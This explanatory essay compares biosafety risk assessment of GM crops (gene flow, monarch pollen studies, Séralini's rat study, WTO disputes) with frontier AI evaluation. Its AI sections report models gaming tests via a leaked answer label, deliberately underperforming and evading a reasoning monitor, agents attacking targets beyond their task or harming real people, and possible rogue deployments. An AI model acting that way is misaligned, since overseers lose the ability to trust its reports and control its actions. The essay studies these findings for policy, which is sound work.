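Oilseed rape, which North Americans call canola, crosses with several of its wild relatives. Suppose a company applies to grow a variety that survives the weedkiller glyphosate.

The new characteristic is glyphosate tolerance. Ordinary oilseed rape also crosses with weeds, so the new hazard is that a cross could pass the tolerance gene to a weed, which farmers could then no longer kill with glyphosate.

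Assessors can draw on published rates to estimate the likelihood. Suzanne Warwick and colleagues reported in 2003 that about 7% of the seedlings from wild turnip plants in Canadian field experiments were hybrids with oilseed rape, and about 13.6% in commercial fields. They found one hybrid among 32,821 wild radish seedlings and none among charlock seedlings. Even at the lower rate, wild turnip crossed with the crop more than 2,000 times as often as wild radish did. A country that has wild radish but no wild turnip would reach a very different estimate from one that has wild turnip, which is why assessors work case by case.

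A gene that passes into a hybrid may not last. Only about 55% of the hybrids' pollen was viable, and in one Quebec population hybrids fell from 85 of about 200 plants in 2002 to 5 of 200 in 2005. But one plant found in 2005 had the tolerance gene and the normal chromosome number of a wild turnip. The team grew 50 of its offspring, and 22 had inherited the gene. The gene had entered the wild population and survived there for several years, mostly or entirely without spraying to favour it.

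The consequences depend on where the weed grows. Mike Wilkinson and colleagues estimated in 2003 that about 32,000 hybrids a year form beside British rivers and another 17,000 among weeds on farmland. People use glyphosate on riverbanks mainly against patches of invasive plants such as Japanese knotweed, so tolerating it gives a plant little advantage in most places there. In a field, tolerance gives the weed a large advantage, and the farmer has to use another herbicide or plough more.

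The overall risk is therefore low for riverbanks and moderate for farms, even though crossing is almost certain wherever wild turnip is common. An assessor could reasonably call the risk manageable if farmers rotate their crops and kill wild turnip by other means before it flowers. The main uncertainty is how fast the gene would spread under regular spraying, so the government could require several years of monitoring at field edges. Another government could accept all these numbers and still refuse because it doesn't want its farmers to use more of the older herbicides.

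### Who assesses and who pays

Article 15 requires the importing country to ensure that somebody assesses the risk before it decides on a shipment of seed. The country can do the assessment itself or require the exporter to do it, and in either case it can make the company that filed the notification pay. At a minimum, the assessment must draw on the information in the notification and other available scientific evidence.

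Letting the exporter do the risk assessment is practical, because it knows the organism best and a small ministry couldn't afford the trials, but the company with the most to gain may then produce most of the evidence. The treaty partly addresses this by leaving the decision to the importing country, whoever writes the assessment. Under Article 21, a company also can't keep a summary of the assessment confidential.

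Article 16 also requires members to try to ensure that every living modified organism is observed for a period suited to its life cycle or generation time before it is used as intended. For an annual crop this means at least a season, and for a tree it could mean decades.

### The dispute over guidance

The annex's two pages of general steps are not much help to an official who has never assessed a crop. In 2008 the members set up an expert group to explain how to apply the annex. Over the next eight years the group wrote a long guidance document, with a "roadmap" through the steps and chapters on special cases such as modified trees and mosquitoes.

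Supporters wanted the guidance document for countries with few assessors of their own. Critics, including the biotechnology industry and several countries that grow modified crops, thought it went beyond Annex III and would make assessments longer without making them better. At their meeting in Cancún in December 2016, the members took note of the document as voluntary guidance but did not endorse it.

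According to the CBD Secretariat's *Decisions of the Tenth Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2023), members then agreed in 2022 to develop additional voluntary guidance on a narrower subject, engineered gene drives, and set up a working group for it. Gene drives are genetic changes that pass to more than the usual half of an organism's offspring and can spread through a wild population. Some campaigners want a moratorium on releasing them. The guidance went to the members' 2024 meeting in Cali, Colombia, and the members returned to risk assessment in Yerevan in October 2026.

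Gene drives are hard to assess under the annex. An assessor can learn about a crop from a small field trial, but an organism designed to spread may move beyond the trial site.

### GPT-6 Astra under the same steps

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cyberattack ability. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the accompanying report on tests and safeguards, is detailed enough to compare with Annex III.

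Identifying the hazard works much as it does for a crop. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. Its experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in, without suggesting how. Astra took 29 hours to develop a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. The security company Irregular tested Astra independently and found it much stronger than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

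OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) identifies two ways this ability could cause harm. Criminals could misuse the model, or the model could attack something on its own initiative. The second risk exists even if OpenAI never releases the model.

Likelihood is much harder to assess, because pollen lands more or less at random, whereas an attacker keeps trying until a request works. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has further safeguards behind the refusals, so this isn't an estimate of the danger. But it shows why a refusal rate can't be used in a risk assessment the way a crossing rate can.

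To test whether its models would attack on their own initiative, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and added tempting targets outside the task. OpenAI's agents had been taking this benchmark when they attacked Hugging Face. Sol went for the added targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This is a real improvement, but OpenAI warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

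To assess the consequences, OpenAI considers three catastrophes: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. In each case it examines whether Astra reduces the skill, time, money or effort that an attacker needs. This usefully measures how much easier an attack becomes, but not the damage it would do, which would depend mostly on the target.

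OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal advisory group made the recommendation, and the company's leadership made the decision. These are the fourth and fifth steps in Annex III, which sets no more precise standard for either. However, an importer can leave the assessment to the exporter but must make the decision itself, whereas OpenAI both did the assessment and decided that the result was good enough.

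The sixth step in Annex III, which addresses uncertainty through more information, risk management or monitoring, carries over best to AI. OpenAI has used all three. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back a large reinforcement learning run until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. It gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities first, and it runs monitors that can stop the model mid-task.

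Outside assessors can also do some of this work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge. An AI version of Article 15 could let a government order such an examination and make the company pay for it.

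A rule like Article 21 would help less. METR could already publish its main conclusions when it assessed Anthropic in October, so requiring a summary would have changed little. Much of the evidence that Anthropic withheld could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and readers had little way to judge whether they would have reached METR's conclusions.

### What has no counterpart in biology

Frontier models have no unmodified parent to serve as a baseline. OpenAI compares Astra with Sol, which was only months old and, as the ExploitGym test showed, not very safe. If assessors compare each model only with the one before, each increase in risk can look small while the total grows a great deal. A better baseline would be what attackers could achieve with the tools available on a fixed date. OpenAI does something similar in biology by comparing models with human experts. On one set of virology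 questions, its threshold was 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored about 56%.

A model can also become more capable after the assessment. Its developer can add abilities with a software update, whereas a seed company can't add traits to plants already in the field, although their genes can spread. OpenAI calls its results "a lower bound on potential capabilities", because better prompts, further training, longer runs or different tools could bring out more. An observation period is therefore hard to define, since nobody knows what would correspond to a growing season. As a partial step, OpenAI restricted Astra's use inside the company for an initial period before giving more staff access. The Protocol's rule that an importer may reopen a decision when new evidence appears would be more useful for AI, provided the developer has kept the model on its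 own servers.

Tests can overstate ability too. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on known software flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one from its training data. OpenAI thought the score might be inflated for this reason and wrote a newer test using flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. In a biology test, some early versions of the model got the number of correct answers from a label the testers had left in the software.

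The most serious difference is that a model can hide what it can do. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second AI system monitored Astra's written reasoning for signs of deliberate failure. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly all of the questions that Sol had failed on purpose but under 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to underperform covertly. Astra was following instructions, and the experiment doesn't show that it underperforms by choice. But a low score on a dangerous-capability test is now weaker evidence of safety than it was for the previous model.

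Testing can itself do harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, reported in August that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. By October it could resume most of them. Biosafety regulators are used to this problem, because a field trial is also a release. Article 16 mentions a risk assessment before an LMO's first release as one way to prevent accidental spread. An AI annex would need to require a similar assessment before the most dangerous tests.

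AI assessment would be cheaper because many governments could share a single assessment. A model that can attack computers over the internet faces much the same software everywhere, whereas a crop may need a separate assessment in each importing country because each has its own wild plants.

### How far to trust the measurements

The best-known measure of general ability is METR's time horizon. METR gives models tasks that people have also done, and finds the task length, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that horizons were doubling every four months on METR's original tasks.

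METR's November update added much longer tasks and some that need judgement. Models kept improving on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues tested public models, which are easier to assess because outsiders can use them freely.

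In an anonymous forum post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could really be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 equals nearly five months of progress.

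The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Benchmark scores may also be a poor guide to how AI performs in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on how AI performs inside companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The gap is too large to ignore, though part of it may come from Naam's method, which converts one benchmark into another before making the comparison.

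A pause that began when the time horizon passed a fixed number of hours would therefore depend on an unreliable measurement. The rate of change is more reliable, so regulators could look more closely when the time horizon suddenly starts growing faster.

Monitoring is also getting less reliable, and assessments of dangerous models increasingly depend on it. Under Annex III, assessors are supposed to consider how sensitive and reliable the methods for detecting an LMO are. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and actions. Before Astra's release, UK AISI found that the model could solve competition mathematics problems without writing down any reasoning, up to problems that take people about 31 minutes. For Sol, the limit was problems that take people under 4 minutes. When told to control some feature of its written reasoning, Astra did so in 93% of samples,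 and Sol in 48%. UK AISI had limited time and did not test whether Astra evades monitors. The 31-minute figure may also be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems before.

The trend goes beyond one model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI report from December, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. An assessor who relies on a monitor as a safeguard should therefore expect to reassess it for every new model.

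### Safety cases

Many AI researchers would prefer a different kind of document, the safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of British nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms must produce one.

An Annex III assessment starts with questions and ends with a recommendation, whereas a safety case starts with a claim that the developer must prove. If important evidence is missing, an importer under the Protocol may refuse or approve, but a developer without a complete safety case may not proceed. The safety case requirement is close to the strong form of precaution, but it is more workable than demanding proof that no harm can ever happen, because people can agree on what "safe enough" means.

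In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out three main arguments that a safety case for an AI model can use: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, its safeguards would prevent one, or it could cause one but can be trusted not to. The first is the easiest to test, and OpenAI gave up that argument for cyberattacks when it rated Astra Critical. The other two rely on monitors and tests of behaviour, for which the recent evidence is worst. Requiring a strict safety case would therefore have been a real obstacle to Astra's release, and might have amounted to a pause.

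That counts for or against safety cases, depending on how dangerous one thinks Astra is. Having to argue for a conclusion also leads a developer to look for evidence that supports it, so a regulator needs its own experts to attack the argument. Annex III's more neutral questions make it somewhat easier to report bad news. The two can work together, with an assessment to find the hazards and a safety case to show that the developer has dealt with them.

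### Should a treaty fix the method?

One objection to an AI annex is that it would fix a method before the science exists. In the Astra system card alone, OpenAI retired several tests that had become too easy or too unreliable. If governments had written those tests into a treaty, developers would still be running them. UK AISI also wants to go slowly. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes working out good practice with developers first, which could inform formal standards later, and says that the institute isn't trying to impose requirements.

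Annex III specifies only the questions to ask, without naming a test, a number of field trials or an acceptable rate of crossing. Assessors could therefore still use it without revision after gene editing and gene drives arrived. An AI version that asked about hazard, likelihood and consequence would likewise remain usable when benchmarks went out of date.

This only partly answers the objection. Without a method for answering the questions, two governments can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and inexperienced officials have little help. The Protocol's members tried to fill the gap with guidance, then argued about the guidance for years.

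An AI annex could keep the six steps and add four questions. What could an attacker have done without the model, using the tools available on a fixed date? What might the model do with better tools than the testers gave it? Could the model have recognised that it was being tested or failed on purpose, and how would the testers know? What prevents the test itself from causing harm?

The tests would belong in separate guidance that can be changed quickly. The Protocol's members decide by consensus, so a few of them could stop the rest from endorsing the 2016 document. An AI test can become useless within months, so it would be better to let a technical body revise the guidance by majority vote.

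## When scientists disagree about the evidence

In May 1999 researchers reported that pollen from insect-resistant maize had killed monarch caterpillars in a laboratory. In September 2012 another team reported tumours and early deaths in rats that ate herbicide-tolerant maize. Newspapers around the world covered both results, and other scientists criticised them. The butterfly dispute was largely over in the United States by the end of 2001, but the rat dispute was still going on in 2019, when a much larger experiment found no harm.

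### Monarch butterflies and Bt pollen

Bt maize makes an insecticidal protein that is also in its pollen. Wind blows the pollen onto nearby milkweed, the only plant that monarch caterpillars eat. John Losey and two colleagues at Cornell University put young caterpillars on milkweed leaves that were dusted with Bt pollen, dusted with ordinary pollen, or clean. After four days, 56% of the caterpillars on Bt pollen were alive, compared with all of the others.

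The result was unsurprising because monarchs are related to the pests the protein was designed to kill. As *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* explains, American regulators had expected some effect on other butterflies and moths but mainly worried about endangered species. Losey's team had shown a hazard, but they had matched the pollen to field conditions by eye rather than measuring it, so nobody could tell how many wild caterpillars would eat a harmful dose.

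Industry and government agencies paid jointly for research to find out. A committee of five chose which projects to fund. It included Eric Sachs of Monsanto, which sold Bt maize, and Margaret Mellon of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the technology, as the USDA Agricultural Research Service records. The teams counted pollen grains on milkweed in real fields and found about 170 per square centimetre inside a maize field and about 14 two metres outside it. Pollen from the two most common types of Bt maize had no short-term effect even at about 1,000 grains. A third type, Bt176, did harm caterpillars at field levels, but farmers grew it on less than 2% of the maize area and it was already leaving the market. (This was the maize that France had supported in 1996.)

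*Impact of Bt corn pollen on monarch butterfly populations* (Sears et al., 2001) combined the results into one estimate of the risk to the population, which is the share of monarchs exposed to the pollen multiplied by the chance that exposure harms them. Suppose half of a region's monarchs grow up in maize fields and 40% of those are caterpillars while pollen is falling. Bt maize covered 19% of the maize area at the time, so 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.19, or 3.8%, of the region's monarchs would eat any Bt pollen. The usual amounts of pollen had no short-term effect, so the chance of harm was close to zero, and the team called the impact negligible.

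But the tests had lasted only days, and a caterpillar may eat pollen for longer. In 2004 Galen Dively and colleagues exposed caterpillars to the pollen throughout their development and found that about 24% fewer became adults. In the example above, that would raise the risk from almost nothing to 0.9% of the population. Dively's estimate for the main maize-growing region was about 0.6%. The 24% figure did not restart the dispute, because it changed only one factor in a calculation both sides already accepted.

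Researchers had also agreed on what they were testing. *Advancing environmental risk assessment for transgenic biofeedstock crops* states the hypothesis that Bt pollen, at realistic levels, harms monarch populations no more than ordinary maize pollen does. Because the hypothesis is about populations, a few dead caterpillars don't refute it. It also leaves out other ways modified crops might affect monarchs. John Pleasants and Karen Oberhauser, who had both worked on the pollen studies, estimated in 2012 that milkweed in the American Midwest had declined by 58% since 1999, as farmers sprayed glyphosate on crops modified to survive it. Scientists still disagree about how much this has reduced monarch numbers. The pollen research tested its hypothesis well but may not have addressed the most important question about monarchs.

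European regulators made similar calculations but reached a more cautious conclusion. Their models combine deaths at each dose of pollen with the dose at each distance from the field. In 2025 EFSA concluded that pollen from MON 810 maize could endanger extremely sensitive butterflies and moths, but that nobody had found a species that sensitive, mainly because researchers had tested so few. Its *Assessment of the 2023 post‐market environmental monitoring report* called the risk hypothetical but advised keeping the maize 20 metres from protected habitats. Some critics wanted more protection, and in 2017 scientists who had built the models replied that these critics had ["failed to understand"](*Response to Kruse-Plass et al. (2017)*) general points about the models.

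### Séralini's rats

Gilles-Éric Séralini of the University of Caen and his colleagues studied NK603, a maize that tolerates the glyphosate weedkiller Roundup. *Republished study* (Séralini et al., 2014) explains that they wanted to know whether signs of liver and kidney trouble they had seen in 90-day data would become serious disease over two years, and whether low doses of Roundup were toxic. They fed some rats unsprayed NK603, fed others NK603 sprayed with Roundup, and gave a third set Roundup in their drinking water, each at three doses. For each sex, there were nine treated groups and one control group, with ten rats in each, so the study compared 180 treated rats with 20 controls.

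The team reported that treated females died two to three times as often as the controls and developed large mammary tumours, and that treated males had more liver and kidney damage. Journalists who wanted an early copy had to agree not to show it to other scientists before publication. The first news stories therefore showed photographs of rats with huge tumours and included no outside criticism.

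The main criticism was that ten rats per group are too few for a study of cancer, especially with the Sprague-Dawley strain, in which many females develop mammary tumours anyway. If the maize had no effect and every female had a 44% chance of a mammary tumour, a group of ten would have about a 9% chance of including seven or more with tumours. There would be a 58% chance that at least one of the nine treated groups had that many. The effects also didn't rise consistently with the dose.

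Séralini replied that he had done a toxicity study, not a cancer study. His supporters added that Monsanto's own 90-day study of NK603 had used the same strain and analysed blood from only ten rats per group. They asked how ten rats could be enough to show safety if they were too few to show harm. This was a fair criticism of the earlier studies, but it doesn't make Séralini's results more reliable. Rats have few tumours in their first months and more as they age, so chance matters much more in a two-year study.

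The journal retracted the paper in November 2013. Its editor had found no fraud but called the results inconclusive. The study's supporters objected that many published results are inconclusive, and noted that a former Monsanto scientist had joined the editorial board earlier that year. The editor said the scientist played no part in the decision. Another journal republished the study in June 2014. Kenya's import ban, which the study had prompted, outlasted the retraction.

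### The publicly funded repeats

The EU was already funding GRACE, a project that fed MON 810 maize to rats for 90 days and for a year and found no harm. After Séralini's paper, the EU also funded G-TwYST, which tested NK603 itself for two years. *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies* (Steinberg, van der Voet et al., 2019) describes a much stronger design than Séralini's, with 50 rats of each sex per group for the cancer part, as international guidelines recommend, and a strain with fewer spontaneous tumours. The team also met interested groups in Vienna before the trials and ran an extra 90-day test with more maize in the diet, which many of those groups had supported.

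The numbers of rats that died or had to be killed early were as follows.

| Diet | Males, of 50 | Females, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maize | 18 | 24 |
| 11% NK603 | 14 | 26 |
| 33% NK603 | 17 | 20 |
| 11% NK603, sprayed with Roundup | 18 | 19 |
| 33% NK603, sprayed with Roundup | 27 | 17 |

Most of the figures show no pattern. The exception is the 27 deaths among males on the highest dose of sprayed maize, compared with 18 among the controls (p = 0.03). But the table contains eight comparisons with a control group. If the maize had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 22% chance of at least one p-value that low. Females on the same diet died less often than their controls.

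Steinberg and colleagues attribute the male deaths to body weight. These males were heavier than the controls, and heavier rats tend to develop fatal pituitary tumours sooner. The share with such tumours was no higher than among the controls (58% against 62%). The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show why the males got heavier, which a determined sceptic could question. The overall conclusion of no harm is still convincing.

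At the final conference of the project that repeated Séralini's study, critics argued that the team should have sprayed the maize with far more Roundup. The team answered that farmers who follow good practice spray less than the critics wanted, and that the EU had not asked for a toxicity test of glyphosate itself. Séralini had tested the maize and Roundup together, so people who cared mostly about Roundup didn't think the new study had answered their concerns.

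### Why only one dispute ended

The monarch researchers settled their question in less than two and a half years, while the two-year rat experiment took more than six years to reach publication. By then Kenya had a ban, and many people had publicly taken sides. In the monarch case, both sides also chose the studies at the start, and they had a deadline because the American registrations of Bt maize were due for renewal in 2001. Everyone could accept that caterpillars ate less pollen outdoors than in the original experiment without having to admit that the experiment was wrong.

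The G-TwYST team did consult critics beforehand, so consultation alone isn't enough. The monarch dispute was easier to settle because it concerned one measurable exposure. The rat dispute also involved the safety of all modified food, the weedkiller, Monsanto's power and the honesty of regulators, and no feeding trial can settle all of those questions.

The same mixture appears in the wider argument about consensus. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a review of more than 900 studies. The committee found no substantiated evidence that food from modified crops was less safe than other food, and no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems. It also warned against sweeping statements about the crops, and called weeds that had evolved resistance to glyphosate a major agricultural problem.

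A year earlier, Angelika Hilbeck and colleagues had published a statement, signed by more than 300 people, that there was no scientific consensus on the safety of GMOs. It appeared in the journal that had republished Séralini's study. The signatories argued that the evidence was too scarce and contradictory to call modified crops safe in general, though they did not call them dangerous. They also argued that nobody had done proper studies of disease in people who ate the crops, and that each crop needed its own assessment.

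Both documents favour judging crops individually and acknowledge gaps in the evidence on long-term effects. On the facts, the Academies have the better case. Their committee compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten modified food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where people had eaten very little, and found no difference suggesting that the food caused disease. The comparison is crude, as the committee accepted, and could miss a small or slow effect. Hilbeck's signatories wanted more proof before anyone used the word "safe". More data might narrow the disagreement, but it is partly about how much risk of being wrong is acceptable.

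Funding is a separate problem. In 2016 Thomas Guillemaud and colleagues found conflicts of interest in 40% of the papers on Bt crops that they examined, and those papers reached conclusions favourable to the companies 50% more often than the others. This doesn't prove bias, since companies may mostly fund research on products they have good reason to think will do well. But it gives honest sceptics a reason to discount company studies, so more company studies won't change their minds.

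### Who may see the evidence

Article 21 of the Protocol is meant to balance commercial secrecy with scrutiny. A company giving notice of a shipment may mark information as confidential, but must justify this if the importing government asks. If the government disagrees, it must tell the company, consult it and offer an internal review before publishing the information. The government may not use confidential information commercially. If the company withdraws its application, the government must keep protecting the commercial information, including any that the two disagree about treating as confidential.

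A company can't keep four items confidential while its application stands: its name and address, a general description of the organism, a summary of the risk assessment, and any emergency response plans. From the summary, the public can learn what the assessor concluded but can't check the work. The government, however, can demand the full evidence before it decides.

Independent scientists needed more than a summary. In 2009 a group of 26 American maize-insect specialists complained to the Environmental Protection Agency that seed companies' licences prevented independent research, because buyers had to agree not to experiment on the seed without permission. Companies later signed broader research agreements with universities. The EU went further by generally publishing the studies that companies submit since 2021, except for information that qualifies as confidential.

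### Evidence bodies for AI

Two international bodies review the evidence on AI. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published its second edition in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts. Despite American objections, the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI the same month. Both bodies summarise research and leave policy to governments.

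They are useful because, like the National Academies' review, they let a government without its own specialists see where most experts stand. But neither can make a company hand over data, and an annual report is slow for this field. If the length of the tasks AI can manage doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between editions.

National institutes can get closer access to models, with the developer's consent. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for testing by a leading British AI safety institute. *USA* (UK Parliament, 2026) records a minister's answer in December, which still described the AI Security Institute's relationship with developers, including Anthropic, as strong. Outsiders can buy access to a released model more easily than the maize specialists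 could get permission to study seed, but they have far less access to the unreleased models that do much of the companies' research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026, METR got an unusually close look at how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and saw internal figures on computing, staffing and the performance of unreleased models. They estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. They guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

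The published data support the estimate only loosely. On Anthropic's own capability index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, but Bot Mutiny reports that the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Deciding between these explanations would require the evidence on algorithmic progress and bottlenecks, much of which Anthropic removed from METR's report.

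The redactions matter because the companies' own reports haven't always been reliable. In May, METR concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and poorly framed questions. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just under two, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

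The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for how much AI accelerates research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR believes that Anthropic has since passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The two sides are close on the facts but differ on how sure one has to be before saying that a threshold has been crossed. The same question divided the National Academies from Hilbeck's signatories.

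METR's independence has limits too. It accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no other payment, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions, a risk that a regulator with a legal right to the evidence wouldn't face.

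In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, again citing the risk of helping other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, that the need to keep the report from competitors was no reason to withhold it from Parliament. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

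Byrne's request resembles Article 21. Under that rule, Anthropic could mark the material as confidential, but the authority deciding on its model would still see it and make the final decision about what to publish. The authority would have to keep its copy secure, since a leaked training method would defeat the purpose of slowing down.

### Paying in advance for the study that could end a pause

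The slow repeat of Séralini's study suggests that a government should arrange the decisive research when it imposes a pause, or preferably earlier. When Ramesh imposed a moratorium on modified brinjal, he wanted independent studies but set no date for them, so the pause could continue simply because the evidence never arrived. The EU now has a partial remedy for food safety. In exceptional cases of serious controversy or conflicting results, the Commission can ask EFSA to commission a publicly funded study to check the evidence.

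For AI, such a study could test whether monitors catch a model that fails on purpose. OpenAI's monitor missed most of GPT-6 Astra's deliberate failures when the company told the model to hide them. A pause that began with a result like that could end when a monitor passed a harder test, for which an outside team designed the attempts. If the monitor caught all 300 independent attempts, the regulator could be about 95% confident that the monitor missed fewer than 1% of attempts of that kind. A levy on developers could fund the study, and a committee like the monarch committee could choose the researchers.

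There are serious difficulties with this. The 300 attempts might not resemble what a more capable model would do on its own, and a larger sample would not fix that. The researchers would also need to run the model during the pause, so the rules would have to allow contained research. The study must also finish in time to be useful. METR's eleven weeks would fit within a pause of a few months, but only if the data access, staff and test were ready when the pause began.

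Both sides would also have to agree beforehand on what each result would mean. Otherwise one side would use an ambiguous figure, like the 27 dead rats, to justify extending the pause, and the other would use it to call the study a waste of money. The most important thing to agree on is what happens by default if the result is unclear. A government could extend the pause once, for a second study with a fixed end date, and then have to make the decision itself, because waiting for every expert to agree would give any persistent minority a veto.

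Even a good study would only answer objections about the facts. Someone who opposes frontier AI because it concentrates power in a few companies has no reason to change their mind when a monitor passes its test. A government that wants to pause for that reason should say so in the law, as the EU did in 2015 when it let member states ban genetically modified crops on grounds other than safety.

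## Trade disputes over precautionary bans

In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina brought a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) against the European Union's (EU) pause on approving genetically modified crops. The case was the first in which trade judges had to apply WTO rules to biotechnology. The EU lost on most of the important points, but the ruling did little to get modified crops into European fields.

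### What the exporters challenged

The case, EC-Biotech, concerned three kinds of measure: the general moratorium on approvals, delays in approving 27 products, and national bans on products that the EU had already approved. *Decision on EU Biotech Strengthens WTO Rules Based System*, published by the Global Farmer Network, which campaigns for the technology, counts nine such bans. Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had imposed them under the EU's safeguard clauses. The exporters did not challenge the EU's approval law itself or ask the panel of trade experts hearing the case to decide whether modified crops were safe.

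The EU first argued that no moratorium existed. This argument had some basis, because the ministers' declaration of June 1999 had no legal force and no document had ever suspended approvals. The panel rejected it. According to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a case history from the Office of the US Trade Representative, the panel found that a moratorium had applied to all products from June 1999 until at least August 2003. It found that five member states, the European Commission or both had maintained the moratorium through their actions and omissions, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law.

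The panel took three years to do work that should take about six months under WTO rules. Both sides repeatedly asked for more time, and together they submitted more than 3,100 documents. The final report, published on 29 September 2006, is 1,087 pages long. An AI pause of a year or two would end before a panel this slow could rule on it. WTO remedies also apply only to the future, so a country that loses has to change its measure but doesn't pay for the trade it blocked in the meantime.

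### A delay without a good reason

Most of the case concerned the WTO's Sanitary and Phytosanitary (SPS) Agreement, which covers measures that protect people, animals and plants from pests, diseases and unsafe food. Its rules on evidence require a scientific basis for a restriction, and its procedural rules require governments to complete their approval procedures "without undue delay".

The panel decided that the general moratorium was not itself an SPS measure because it was a decision about when to finish approvals rather than what level of safety to require. The rules on delay therefore applied to it but the rules on evidence did not, so the EU never had to show that the moratorium had a scientific basis. *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, a commentary for the American Society of International Law, points out that the panel could have treated the moratorium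 as one way of applying the EU's approval law, which did count as an SPS measure. The panel would then have had to examine the science.

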